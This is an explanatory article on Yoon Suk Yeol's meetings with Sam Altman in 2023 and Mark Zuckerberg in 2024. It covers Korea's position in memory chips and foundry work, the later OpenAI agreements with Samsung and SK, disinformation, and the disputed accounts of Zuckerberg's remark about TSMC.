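# Yoon Suk Yeol's meetings with Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, 2023–2024

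## Why a South Korean president was meeting technology executives

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol met the heads of two American AI companies in Seoul. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which developed the chatbot ChatGPT, came on 9 June 2023 during a world tour. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, came on 29 February 2024 during a tour of Asia. The meetings covered AI, Korean chips, startups, disinformation and regulation. Most public information about the meetings comes from Yoon's presidential office in Yongsan, Seoul.

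Yoon, a former star prosecutor who had entered politics a year earlier, became president on 10 May 2022. South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025 (Associated Press, 2025), four months after he briefly imposed martial law.

### Diplomacy as export promotion

Both meetings fit a practice that Yoon had announced well before either took place. In *2023 New Year Address to Nation by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2023) promised to "personally attend to our export strategy" and to focus all diplomacy on the economy. He argued that the World Trade Organization was weakening, protectionism was growing, and governments had begun to bundle security, trade and technology cooperation together. If that is right, a president who negotiates about security is already negotiating about trade, so it makes some sense for him to promote exports too. His commitments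 were conventional: $50 billion in overseas orders, with infrastructure, nuclear power and defence as the new export engines, and a record 360 trillion won in trade finance. The address mentioned AI once, in a list of strategic technologies that included aerospace and bio-engineering.

Within three weeks Yoon had acted on the promise. He took a delegation of 100 companies to the United Arab Emirates and secured a $30 billion investment pledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'No.1 Salesperson' President Yoon* (2023). He then flew to the World Economic Forum in Davos, where on 18 January he hosted a lunch for foreign executives, including the heads of Intel, IBM, Qualcomm and Blackstone. The chairmen of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG also attended. Yoon called himself the country's "No. 1 salesperson" and urged his guests to visit him at any time, according to the South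 Korean presidential office's *President Yoon tells global CEOs 'Korea and my office are open'* (2023).

Yoon also asked the executives to let him know if Korean systems did not meet global standards, and said that, with a lot of foreign investment, the government would be able to adjust them (The Korea Times, 2023). This was close to an explicit offer to change rules in exchange for investment, and he made it during the part of the lunch that was open to the press.

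The best-known case came three months later, on 24 April 2023, when Yoon arrived in the United States for a state visit and met Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos at Blair House, the US government's guesthouse. The meeting was his first official engagement of the trip, ahead of his summit with President Joe Biden. Gordon (2023), in *South Korean president’s first meeting in the U.S. wasn’t with Joe Biden*, reported that Netflix announced afterwards that it would invest $2.5 billion in Korean content over four years, double what it had invested in the country since 2016.

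Netflix had probably decided to spend the money before the meeting, which gave both sides an occasion to announce it. A company is unlikely to settle a four-year budget in one conversation. Sarandos attributed the decision to confidence in the Korean creative industry, and Netflix had reported in January that 60% of its users had watched at least one Korean-made show in the previous year. The announcement was valuable to a president who wanted to show results at home, but it is weak evidence that his salesmanship changed what the company did.

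Yoon had also met Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, before he received Altman. The day before Altman's visit, a senior official in the presidential office explained to reporters why the president met businesspeople. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Meets Sam Altman, OpenAI CEO and 'Father of ChatGPT'* reports the official as saying that they offered entrepreneurial inspiration that officials and politicians did not, and that this seemed to act as "national energy". The official did not mention an order, an investment or a rule in this explanation, and added that Yoon tried to meet the leaders of global companies whenever he could.

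On 27 June 2023, less than three weeks after the Altman meeting, Yoon told his cabinet that "sales diplomacy" and deregulation had drawn large investments into the country. His main example, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon says his 'sales diplomacy' helped attract massive investments* (2023), was Saemangeum, an industrial complex on reclaimed land in the southwest. It had attracted 6.6 trillion won (about $5 billion) from 30 companies in the year since he took office, more than four times the pledges of the preceding nine years. The causal claim is Yoon's own, and he also credited better relations with the United States and Japan in the same sentence. By December he had made 13 foreign trips that year. The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Tour No. 13... Economic Gains Achieved but 'Tilted Diplomacy'* reported criticism that his diplomacy leaned too far towards Washington and Tokyo and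 risked being superficial.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Korean chips came up in both meetings. The kinds of cooperation possible depend on which companies do which work in the chip industry. Several companies contribute to each AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models.

Chip production begins with design. A company such as Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, decides what the chip must do, works out the circuit logic, and uses specialised software to turn that logic into a physical layout. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designers work to one particular manufacturing process from the start, using technical information that the manufacturer supplies, so they cannot simply take a finished design to another manufacturer.

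Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send their layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The foundry shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, which works like a stencil, onto a 30-centimetre silicon disc, then etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this cycle layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and its main rival is Samsung Electronics.

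The processor then needs memory. Memory chips store data, while system chips, which Korean sources also call non-memory chips, compute or control. An accelerator processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers pair it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They ship it to TSMC, which mounts it beside the processor in a single package. Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after accelerator at the time of the two meetings, has room for six HBM stacks around the processor.

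Manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and install the boards in servers, which data-centre operators put in racks. The servers also need DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Liu and Ju (2023), in *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*, estimated that an AI server held 1.2 to 1.7 terabytes of DRAM, compared with 500 to 600 gigabytes in a general server. The AI server figure does not include the HBM inside the accelerators.

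Samsung was both a foundry and a memory supplier for Nvidia. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia named TSMC and Samsung as foundries it used, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as its memory suppliers.

### Strong in memory, far behind in foundry work

The market researcher TrendForce publishes estimates for each of these businesses. Liu and Ju of TrendForce gave the HBM figures. Evertiq's *Top DRAM makers of Q423* lists the DRAM shares, and its *Top 10 foundries report nearly 20% QoQ revenue decline in 1Q23* and *Global top 10 foundries Q4 revenue up 7.9%* list the foundry shares.

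| Market | Period | Korean companies | Largest foreign company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Samsung 45.5%, SK hynix 31.8% | Micron 19.2% | Evertiq |
| HBM | 2023 (forecast of April 2023) | SK hynix 53%, Samsung 38% | Micron 9% | Liu and Ju |
| Foundry | First quarter of 2023 | Samsung 12.4% | TSMC 60.1% | Evertiq |
| Foundry | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Samsung 11.3% | TSMC 61.2% | Evertiq |

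The two Korean companies together sold more than three-quarters of the world's DRAM and, according to the forecast, about nine-tenths of its HBM. Samsung was a distant second in foundry work, and its share had fallen from 15.8% at the end of 2022. Estimates of its share vary somewhat, and Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Companies’ Share by Revenue, Q4 2023* lists Samsung at 14%, with TSMC again at 61%.

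The gap was wider still in the advanced chipmaking that mattered for AI. TrendForce's *Global Top 10 Foundries Q4 Revenue Up 7.9%* (2024) attributed two-thirds of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2023 to its most advanced processes, while Samsung's new smartphone orders were mostly for much older ones. TSMC earned $19.66 billion from foundry work that quarter, and Samsung earned $3.62 billion.

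The imbalance was starker for the country as a whole. *Semiconductor*, a guide for foreign investors from the South Korean trade and investment agency KOTRA, gives Korea 60.5% of the world memory market in 2022 and 3.1% of the system chip market, a market two and a half times as large as memory. Chips made up 18.9% of all Korean exports that year, and memory brought in more than half of the chip earnings. Memory is also a volatile business. An industry factbook cited in Daum's *Global demand for chips boosts Korean presence in market as competition rises* (2025) puts Korea's share of the entire chip market at 13.8% in 2023 and 21.1% in 2024. The share rose because worldwide memory revenue jumped by 79.3% over the same period.

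Korean governments had been trying to raise the country's share of the system chip market since before Yoon took office. The official goal was to go from 3% to 10% by 2030, and LeidenAsiaCentre's *Country Chapter South Korea* (2025) traces a separate target, a fifth of the world market for AI chips by the same year, to a 2020 plan. In March 2023, Yoon's government announced a cluster of chip plants near Seoul, for which Samsung was to provide some 300 trillion won (about $230 billion) over 20 years, according to DW's *Samsung to build 'world's largest' chip cluster in S. Korea* (2023). The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Invests 300 Trillion Won in Semiconductor Cluster* described the purpose as expanding foundry capacity to compete with TSMC.

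### What each side could want

The presidential office spoke only of inspiration, so the motives described here are inferred from these positions. The most obvious Korean interest was in customers. A foundry with new plants on the way and a shrinking market share needs companies to commit their designs to it, and in 2023 demand for advanced chips was growing fastest among companies building AI. The next interest was investment, and the Netflix announcement had shown that pairing an investment with a presidential meeting could bring good publicity.

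Korean chipmakers' interests sometimes conflicted, however. SK hynix sold HBM that ended up in packages assembled at TSMC, so TSMC's success could benefit SK hynix while hurting Samsung's foundry. Eight days before Zuckerberg's meeting with Yoon, Emerald's *South Korean chipmakers’ competition will intensify* (2024) warned that an alliance between SK hynix and TSMC would make a formidable competitor for Samsung. A foreign executive could buy a lot of Korean memory without helping the Korean foundry business, the part of the industry the government most wanted to build up.

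The AI companies were short of chips. In mid-2023, SemiAnalysis's *AI Expansion* expected the shortage to last through the second quarter of 2024, mainly because TSMC had limited capacity for packaging processors together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory became the tighter constraint later, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes HBM as perhaps the most binding one by late 2025. Korea's bargaining position was therefore probably weaker at the time of the two meetings than two years later.

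It also depended on the kind of buyer. Liu and Ju counted Meta among the main users of servers with Nvidia's accelerators, but Nvidia chooses the foundry and the memory supplier for those accelerators. A company that designs its own accelerator, or is considering doing so, has to find a foundry and a source of HBM itself, and only such a company could give Samsung's foundry the order it lacked.

Samsung and SK hynix are private companies that choose their own customers, so Yoon could not supply their chips himself. He could arrange introductions, and the chairmen of Samsung and SK travelled with him to Washington, as they had joined him in Davos. His government could also offer faster approvals and tax support, which KOTRA puts at 15 to 25% for investment in chip plants and 30 to 50% for research and development.

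South Korea was a market as well as a supplier for OpenAI and Meta, whose products reach the public directly. Netflix's growth suggests how valuable Asia and the Pacific could be to a consumer technology company. According to Gordon, the region accounted for 1.46 million of the 1.75 million subscribers Netflix added in one quarter.

Both sides had an interest in regulation. Yoon was promoting international norms for AI, and his proposals would have carried more weight with the support of the companies subject to them. The companies had reason to want rules that suited their products, and Yoon had already invited foreign executives to tell him where Korean rules departed from global standards. Executives could take that as a promise of fewer requirements unique to Korea, while Yoon's government might have had in mind a global standard that it had helped to write.

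## The June 2023 meeting with Sam Altman and what followed with OpenAI

South Korea's startup ministry invited Altman to Seoul. Its minister, Lee Young, contacted him in March 2023, when he had no plans to visit Korea, and he readily agreed. When he arrived on Friday 9 June, he had already visited 18 countries on his tour, five of them that week, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI, Will It Invest and Collaborate with Korean Startups?* He usually travelled alone or with a few executives, but he brought a large group to Seoul, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, whose wife is Korean. Talks in other countries had centred on regulation, but the Korean ministry mainly wanted to discuss startups.

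### What Altman said in public

At 11 a.m. Altman took questions from about 100 startup founders in the 63 Building, a Seoul skyscraper. After lunch with the minister and meetings with startups, he spoke to about 1,000 people at an event that OpenAI hosted with the investment firm SoftBank Ventures.

Altman said that OpenAI was exploring more investment in Korean startups and would be "very excited" to look into developing AI accelerators jointly, according to The Korea Times' *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation* (2023). He seems to have had in mind startups that use OpenAI's models, since Kim (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he's ready to invest*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI loved to support people "building on our platform". Such startups pay OpenAI to use its models, so supporting them also wins customers. KED Global's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks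 help from Korean startups, chipmakers* (2023) reported that Altman was also considering an office in Seoul and said he was already in talks with Korean chipmakers.

The ministry made two proposals that day, before Altman reached the president's office. It suggested a startup support programme like the one it ran with Google. OpenAI replied that it held workshops for developers and would discuss what it could do for Korean companies. The ministry also proposed developing AI chips together, and OpenAI reportedly responded well.

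### An hour with Yoon

Yoon met Altman at Yongsan for about an hour, with Brockman and Lee Young present. Reporters heard Altman's earlier remarks themselves but relied on a written briefing from Yoon's office for this conversation. The office chose what to include, and news outlets translated its Korean text into English, so the exact wording is less reliable than the substance.

Yoon began with ChatGPT's popularity and mentioned that he had tried it himself, but the translations differ on how he used it. In *President Yoon meets with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*, the reporter Kayla Lee writes that he tested ChatGPT by asking it questions while he wrote his New Year's address. Daum's *Altman pinpoints chips as Korea's focus in talks with Yoon* (2023) and The Korea Times agree. The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Meeting President Yoon* reports that he asked ChatGPT to draft the address.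 The first version is safer because three of the four outlets support it. Yoon found the results plausible, and none of the outlets reports that he used any of ChatGPT's text in the speech.

Altman replied that Korea was among the countries that used ChatGPT most and had the technological base to develop it further. He said that Korean startups could compete internationally and that OpenAI would do its best to support them. Lee Young then told Yoon that the ministry and OpenAI had discussed mentoring, incubation, technology exchanges, and cooperation with startups that work on system chips.

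Yoon asked where Korea and other countries could use ChatGPT's technology, and what they would need. Brockman expected people to use it in every field of human activity. He said this would require hardware such as chips, software that serves individuals, and supporting laws. Earlier that day, he had said that rules should differ by sector and that governments should first study how people use AI and run small trials.

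Yoon then said that no country could do everything and asked what Korea should focus on. Altman said semiconductors, because AI would need non-memory chips and the enormous amount of data would also sharply raise demand for memory. He added that OpenAI used many Taiwanese chips, but that even if Taiwan kept supplying them, the world would need Korean chips too, which was why many countries wanted to work with Korea.

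Altman was right about memory, which was in very short supply by 2026. But his advice contained little that was new to Yoon, since Korea already relied heavily on chip exports. It was also what one would expect from a customer, because OpenAI was short of accelerators, and another supplier would have eased the shortage and given it more bargaining power. The Taiwanese chips he mentioned were presumably accelerators from TSMC, so a Korean alternative would have had to come from Samsung's foundry.

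Yoon then said that international norms against ChatGPT's side effects had to keep pace with the technology's rapid development. Altman agreed that norms should reduce risks to society and protect individual interests, and said he hoped Korea would take the lead. When Yoon asked for a message to Korean companies and the public, Altman suggested that Korea expand production capacity for system chips, remove restrictions on business so that an AI ecosystem could grow, and lead the work on international norms.

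Yoon's government was already acting on the first suggestion, since it had announced the chip cluster near Seoul three months earlier. In January 2024 it published a larger plan for 13 new chip plants and three research facilities. Private companies were to invest 622 trillion won (about $466 billion) by 2047, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is meeting the world’s top two producers* (Yoolim Lee, 2024).

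### Could Altman want fewer restrictions and global rules?

Altman's second and third suggestions may conflict, depending partly on which restrictions he meant. Kayla Lee and The Asia Business Daily report that he referred to restrictions on business in general. If so, there is little tension, because a country can make it easier to run a company and still support international controls on dangerous AI. The Korea Times reports that he asked specifically for fewer regulations on AI products and services, which would mean he wanted Korea to loosen its rules on the same technology he wanted the world to regulate.

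Even the narrower request is consistent if the national and global rules apply to different AI systems, and OpenAI had proposed something similar 18 days earlier. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that they expected projects to build AI far more capable than any that existed would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but it would have authority only over projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, according to the passage quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. A Korean startup that used ChatGPT to process shipping documents would be far below any such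 threshold.

Altman repeated the watchdog proposal in Abu Dhabi a few days before he reached Seoul, and in an interview with a Japanese newspaper in February 2025. In May 2023 he and hundreds of experts also signed a statement that called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. He seems to have held the view steadily rather than adopting it for the tour.

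He was much vaguer about what the rules should contain. At the public events in Seoul, he said that very powerful systems required global cooperation and that the speed of change worried him most. He argued that societies could adapt to almost any change in the labour market over two generations, but that adapting within ten years would be a new kind of challenge. *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation to regulate AI* reports that he "gave little detail" when asked which regulations he favoured, and said that for now it made sense for countries to take different approaches. KED Global reported that he also said regulation "should not hinder innovation".

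Altman's position was therefore coherent, but it would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. The strictest rules would have applied to systems nobody had built yet, and OpenAI's existing products would have faced lighter ones.

*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on 20 June, reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. In 2022 the company had repeatedly told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", a category with legal requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. These systems included GPT-3, a precursor to ChatGPT, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June contained amendments OpenAI had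 proposed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*.

The lobbying does not show that Altman was insincere about extreme risks, because GPT-3 was nowhere near the capabilities that the watchdog was meant to control. Brockman's remarks in Seoul suggest another defence. If rules should depend on the sector and the use, regulators should look at what a hospital or a bank does with a general-purpose model, and the model itself need not count as high risk. This view is reasonable but convenient for OpenAI, since it moves much of the burden from the developer to its customers. None of the published versions of the conversation has Yoon asking Altman which international norms he wanted Korea to champion, which would have been useful to know.

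### Ten startups, and who paid them

The startup programme was the first concrete result of the visit. The ministry and OpenAI agreed on it at their roundtable in June, according to Wowtale's *OpenAI Selects 10 Korean Startups for AI Support Program*. Of 220 applicants, 14 remained after a selection event in Korea in December. In March 2024 those 14 presented their businesses to executives at OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the ministry chose ten, partly based on OpenAI's evaluations.

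Each company could receive up to 200 million won (about $150,000), but sources disagree on who paid. The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Shares Know-How with Korean Developers through 'OpenAI Hands-On Event'* attributes the money to OpenAI. Wowtale and The Korea Daily's *OpenAI to ‘hopefully’ partner with Samsung and SK, CEO Sam Altman says* attribute it to the ministry. The ministry probably paid, because the latter two reports covered the selection itself and list OpenAI's contribution separately, as access to its services, mentoring and consulting.

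The Korean government offered up to 2 billion won (about $1.5 million) in total to help Korean companies build on an American company's product. That may have been good value if the companies did well, but it was not the investment Altman had said OpenAI was exploring.

The ten companies worked in areas including sleep analysis, carbon accounting for shipping and maths education. None was a chip company, although Lee Young had told Yoon about cooperation with system-chip startups. One, Learn Korean in Korean, supplied data to improve ChatGPT's Korean, a goal Altman had named in Seoul. OpenAI invited all ten to a private developer event in Seoul in February 2025.

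### From factory tours to letters of intent

Altman returned to Korea in January 2024 to see the chipmakers. He was trying to raise billions of dollars for a network of chip factories, although the purpose of the trip was unclear. A person familiar with his plans told Yoolim Lee that he would tour Samsung's plants in Pyeongtaek and meet the heads of its foundry and memory businesses. He was also due to meet the chief executive of SK hynix and Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent, SK Group. In March, nine months after his conversation with Yoon, he told the startups in California that Samsung and SK hynix were "fantastic" and that they would "hopefully" work with OpenAI.

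The first written agreements followed on 1 October 2025, almost six months after Yoon's removal from office. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, met Altman and the chairmen of Samsung and SK in Seoul, and the two groups signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month. A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production to be made into chips. The target equalled around 40% of the world's DRAM output, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*.

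This would be an extraordinary amount for one customer, but *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the figure as a production target rather than a binding order. OpenAI's other agreements that day were just as tentative. It agreed with the science ministry, SK Telecom and three Samsung companies to explore or assess possible data centres in Korea.

Yoon's meeting probably had little to do with the letters. Altman was in talks with Korean chipmakers before he met Yoon, and OpenAI's need for memory grew with its data-centre plans. Samsung and SK hynix sold most of the world's DRAM, so any company that wanted that much had to approach them. Yoon's attention may have helped build the relationship, but neither OpenAI nor The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman* mentions the 2023 meeting in its account of the agreements. Yoon's government has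 a better claim to credit for inviting Altman, who had not planned to come to Korea.

The letters also concerned memory, in which Korea was already strong. Yoon's government had wanted more foundry work, but the first order went to Taiwan. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models designed with the American company Broadcom, and said TSMC would manufacture it. Samsung's prospects improved on 9 September, when Harrison Kim, who heads OpenAI's Korean office, spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on OpenAI's next-generation chips. Kim did not elaborate, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

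Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* points out that it was also unclear whether Samsung would become a second manufacturer of Jalapeño or make a different processor. A large order would be close to what Altman described to Yoon in 2023, with Korean system chips adding to the supply from Taiwan. The companies had not announced such an order by December 2026.

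OpenAI has made more progress in selling to Samsung. According to the October 2025 announcement, Samsung and SK would consider using ChatGPT in their operations, and by September 2026 Kim was calling Samsung one of the world's largest users of ChatGPT.

### San Francisco and the memory shortage

Lee Jae Myung met Altman again in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026), Lee asked Altman to play a greater role in Korea's plans for a chip cluster and AI data centres, and Altman called Korea one of the most important countries in AI development. The report mentions no specific commitment from Altman. Yoon had also asked Altman for help in 2023, and Altman had praised Korea then too.

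Other companies signed agreements totaling $950 billion during the visit. Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding worth $200 billion through 2030, covering memory, foundry work and packaging. SK Group's agreements were worth $750 billion over five years, including more than $500 billion with Nvidia. *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) lists no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could still benefit indirectly, because Broadcom helps design its chips and might have Samsung make some of them.

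Chey said at the event that OpenAI would need huge amounts of computing power and that SK wanted to supply it directly, according to InternetUA's *Президент Південної Кореї зібрав ШІ-гігантів на саміті в Сан-Франциско* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. Direct supply was apparently still a goal nearly ten months after the letters of intent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, confirmed there that his company already had supply agreements with Samsung and SK hynix.

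By the time Altman next visited Korea, on 30 and 31 October 2026, demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) far exceeded what the chipmakers could supply. Samsung had sold all the HBM it could make in 2027. SK hynix said that firm contracts and continuing negotiations accounted for its production through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027, partly because a larger share would be the newest, expensive generation.

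Altman spoke to about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey, but neither Samsung nor SK announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. By December 2026, the companies had not announced a binding order or any deliveries under the 2025 letters.

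## The February 2024 meeting with Mark Zuckerberg and what followed with Meta

When Zuckerberg came to Seoul, Meta was already designing its own chips, which made it the kind of customer Samsung's foundry needed. Meta had unveiled two chips in May 2023, both manufactured by TSMC, but OpenAI had no chip of its own when Altman met Yoon. Meta could in principle take later versions of its in-house accelerators, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), to a different foundry. Meta asked for the meeting with Yoon, according to The Korea Daily's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg discuss online disinformation, AI cooperation in South Korea*, whereas the Korean government had invited Altman.

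Zuckerberg flew from Japan to South Korea on 27 February 2024, his first publicly known visit in about ten years, and met with companies the next day. The Asia Business Daily reports that he spent an hour and a half at lunch at LG Electronics, about an hour with startups, and two hours and twenty minutes at dinner with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong. According to people at the startup meeting, he mainly wanted to know how well Koreans were using Llama 2, then Meta's latest language model. He met Yoon for 30 minutes on the morning of 29 February, then left for a wedding in India.

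Any serious talk about chips probably took place at the Samsung dinner, since Samsung chooses its own foundry customers. Samsung declined to comment on the dinner and Meta said nothing about it, so almost everything publicly known about Zuckerberg's views on Samsung's foundry comes from Yoon's staff.

### What Yoon offered

An official told reporters that Yoon had reviewed possible areas of cooperation until late the night before the meeting. Yoon's policy chief, Sung Tae-yoon, said on the record that Yoon first spoke about the fierce competition for AI chips, then asked Zuckerberg to work closely with Korean companies, which ranked first and second in the world in memory (Jie, 2024, *Yoon, Zuckerberg discuss AI, digital ecosystem in Seoul*).

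He also suggested that Korea could be an "excellent platform" for Meta's AI, because Korean companies made smart home appliances, wearable devices and smart cars. This suited Meta's strategy of letting other companies download Llama and build it into their own products, since Meta gained when large manufacturers adopted it. But the same strategy meant that a Korean manufacturer could use Llama without the president's help.

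Yoon's last proposal was to cooperate on research and training for the metaverse, the shared virtual spaces after which Zuckerberg had renamed his company in 2021. He said Meta would benefit from working with Korean makers of headsets for extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. He added that Korean industry was ready to support whatever Meta "imagined and designed", and that the government would help companies from the two countries work together if necessary.

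The published accounts don't mention a sum of money, a project, a deadline or AI regulation. Either nobody brought up regulation or Yoon's office left it out. The Asia Business Daily had expected Zuckerberg to press for changes to the rules. Meta had some reason to raise the subject, since Korea's privacy regulator had fined it 30.8 billion won (about $23 million) in September 2022 for illegally collecting users' information and using it for advertising.

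### The LG headset

The headset proposal was the most concrete part of the pitch, but LG had discussed it with Zuckerberg the day before. KED Global's *Meta's AI, XR push to gain speed with Korea's support* (2024) reports that the two companies agreed to jointly develop a headset to compete with Apple's Vision Pro and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2025. LG would contribute the content services from its smart TVs, and Meta its XR technology. They also discussed putting the upcoming Llama 3 model into LG's appliances, which number about 800 million according to KED Global and over 500 million according to The Asia Business Daily.

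LG Electronics was more cautious in its press release, *메타(Meta)와 전략적 협업 XR(확장현실) 신사업 본격 가속도* (2024), which describes detailed talks about next-generation devices but specifies no product or launch date. LG's chief executive, Cho Joo-wan, tried on Meta's Quest 3 headset and Ray-Ban smart glasses during the talks.

Yoon deserves little credit for this partnership. LG had set up an XR unit at the end of 2023, and its executives had already met Zuckerberg by the time Yoon recommended Korean headset makers to him.

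### A doctored video and an election

Yoon also wanted Meta to act against disinformation, partly because he had been a target of it himself. He told Zuckerberg about the fake videos of him. On 23 February, six days before the meeting, the state-run Korea Communications Standards Commission had blocked a viral video doctored to make Yoon seem to admit involvement in corruption. According to The Korea Daily, copies were still circulating on social media, including Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

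South Koreans were due to elect a new National Assembly on 10 April, and Yoon pointed out that many other countries would vote that year too. He called fake news and AI-assisted manipulation a serious threat to liberal democracy. According to the Asia Business Daily, which gives the fullest account of his request, he asked platform companies such as Meta to quickly monitor and act against "fake news and various deceptive acts".

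Zuckerberg reportedly replied that Meta was actively working to prevent election fraud and could work with foreign governments, including Korea's National Election Commission, to control misinformation. None of the accounts mentions a promise to remove the video or to meet the commission by a certain date.

There is a good case for Yoon's request. A fabricated presidential confession a few weeks before a national vote could mislead voters about something that matters to their choice, and a platform can limit its spread much faster than a court can. The public also has an interest in knowing that the president did not say it, whatever they think of him.

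But Yoon was poorly placed to make the request, because he was the target of the video and his party was on the ballot, although he was not. "Fake news" is also much broader than doctored video, and governments can stretch it to cover satire or unwelcome reporting. A company that wants permits, contracts or lighter rules from a government may remove more than the law requires when the head of that government complains in person. The election commission would be a better channel, because it is independent of the president and can apply the same standard to every party. Zuckerberg's answer implied this, perhaps unintentionally.

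### Who brought up TSMC?

The meeting is best known for a remark about TSMC, which came from a second official in the presidential office, whom none of the newspapers named. Sung does not seem to have relayed the remark, since Shin and Lee (2024), who covered his briefing for Reuters, do not mention TSMC.

The Korea Daily, The Asia Business Daily, The Korea Herald (in Jie's article) and The Korea Times (in *Meta to partner with Samsung to reduce reliance on TSMC*) all reported what this official said. The four accounts agree that Zuckerberg described Samsung as a giant of the foundry business and said this could be a key point in working with it, but they disagree about the rest.

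| Account | Who raised dependence on TSMC | Whether Zuckerberg wanted to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Korea Times | Zuckerberg, who called the situation "volatile" | Yes, according to the presidential office |
| Jie | Zuckerberg | Not stated |
| The Korea Daily | Zuckerberg | Yes, he expressed a desire to |
| The Asia Business Daily | Yoon | Not stated, but he agreed that Samsung was important |

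If Zuckerberg brought up the dependence himself and said he wanted less of it, he was telling a head of state about Meta's plans, but if Yoon brought it up and Zuckerberg agreed that Samsung was an important company, he was being polite to his host.

One sentence appears to have caused much of the confusion. The Korea Times quotes the official as explaining that Zuckerberg's remarks "mean" Samsung could help to stabilise Meta's heavy reliance on TSMC, given the geopolitical situation. The Asia Business Daily attributes almost the same sentence to Yoon, speaking to Zuckerberg. Neither version presents it as Zuckerberg's own words. The official probably said it once, and because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, reporters may have had to work out whose view it was.

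Three of the four accounts say Zuckerberg raised the subject, but they all rely on the same official, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of the accounts also contain errors. The Korea Daily says TSMC designs Meta's chips, but TSMC manufactures them. The Asia Business Daily, in a machine-assisted translation, refers to the recent election of Tsai Ing-wen as Taiwan's president, but Lai Ching-te won that election.

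The safest conclusion is that the two men discussed Meta's dependence on TSMC and that Zuckerberg praised Samsung's foundry. He may well have wanted a second supplier, as most buyers with a single supplier would. But the official worked for a president who was trying to win orders for Samsung, and so had an obvious reason to present general praise as a business plan. Yoon then told Zuckerberg that the government was already supporting Samsung's investments in AI and system chips near Seoul.

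Meta's Korean office declined to confirm what Zuckerberg had said. This is weak evidence either way, because Meta would have had reason to avoid offending TSMC even if the official's account was accurate.

### From a remark to a "switch"

Technology sites soon reported the remark as a decision. Zuhair wrote in Wccftech's *Meta Switching To Samsung Foundry For AI Chips* that Meta was leaving TSMC, citing The Korea Times, which had reported only an intention to work with Samsung. Zuhair also reported that Zuckerberg had called Samsung the "world's largest chip maker", whereas The Korea Times's wording was "one of the largest foundry companies". TweakTown began its story by saying that Zuckerberg "has said that he will be working with Samsung", and mentioned the presidential office only afterwards.

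A week later, the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News reported that Samsung was poised to win orders for Meta's next AI chips on its 2-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *Speculations Arise on Samsung's Partnership with Meta* (2024). Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. TrendForce traced the talk of a partnership back to The Korea Times and its anonymous official.

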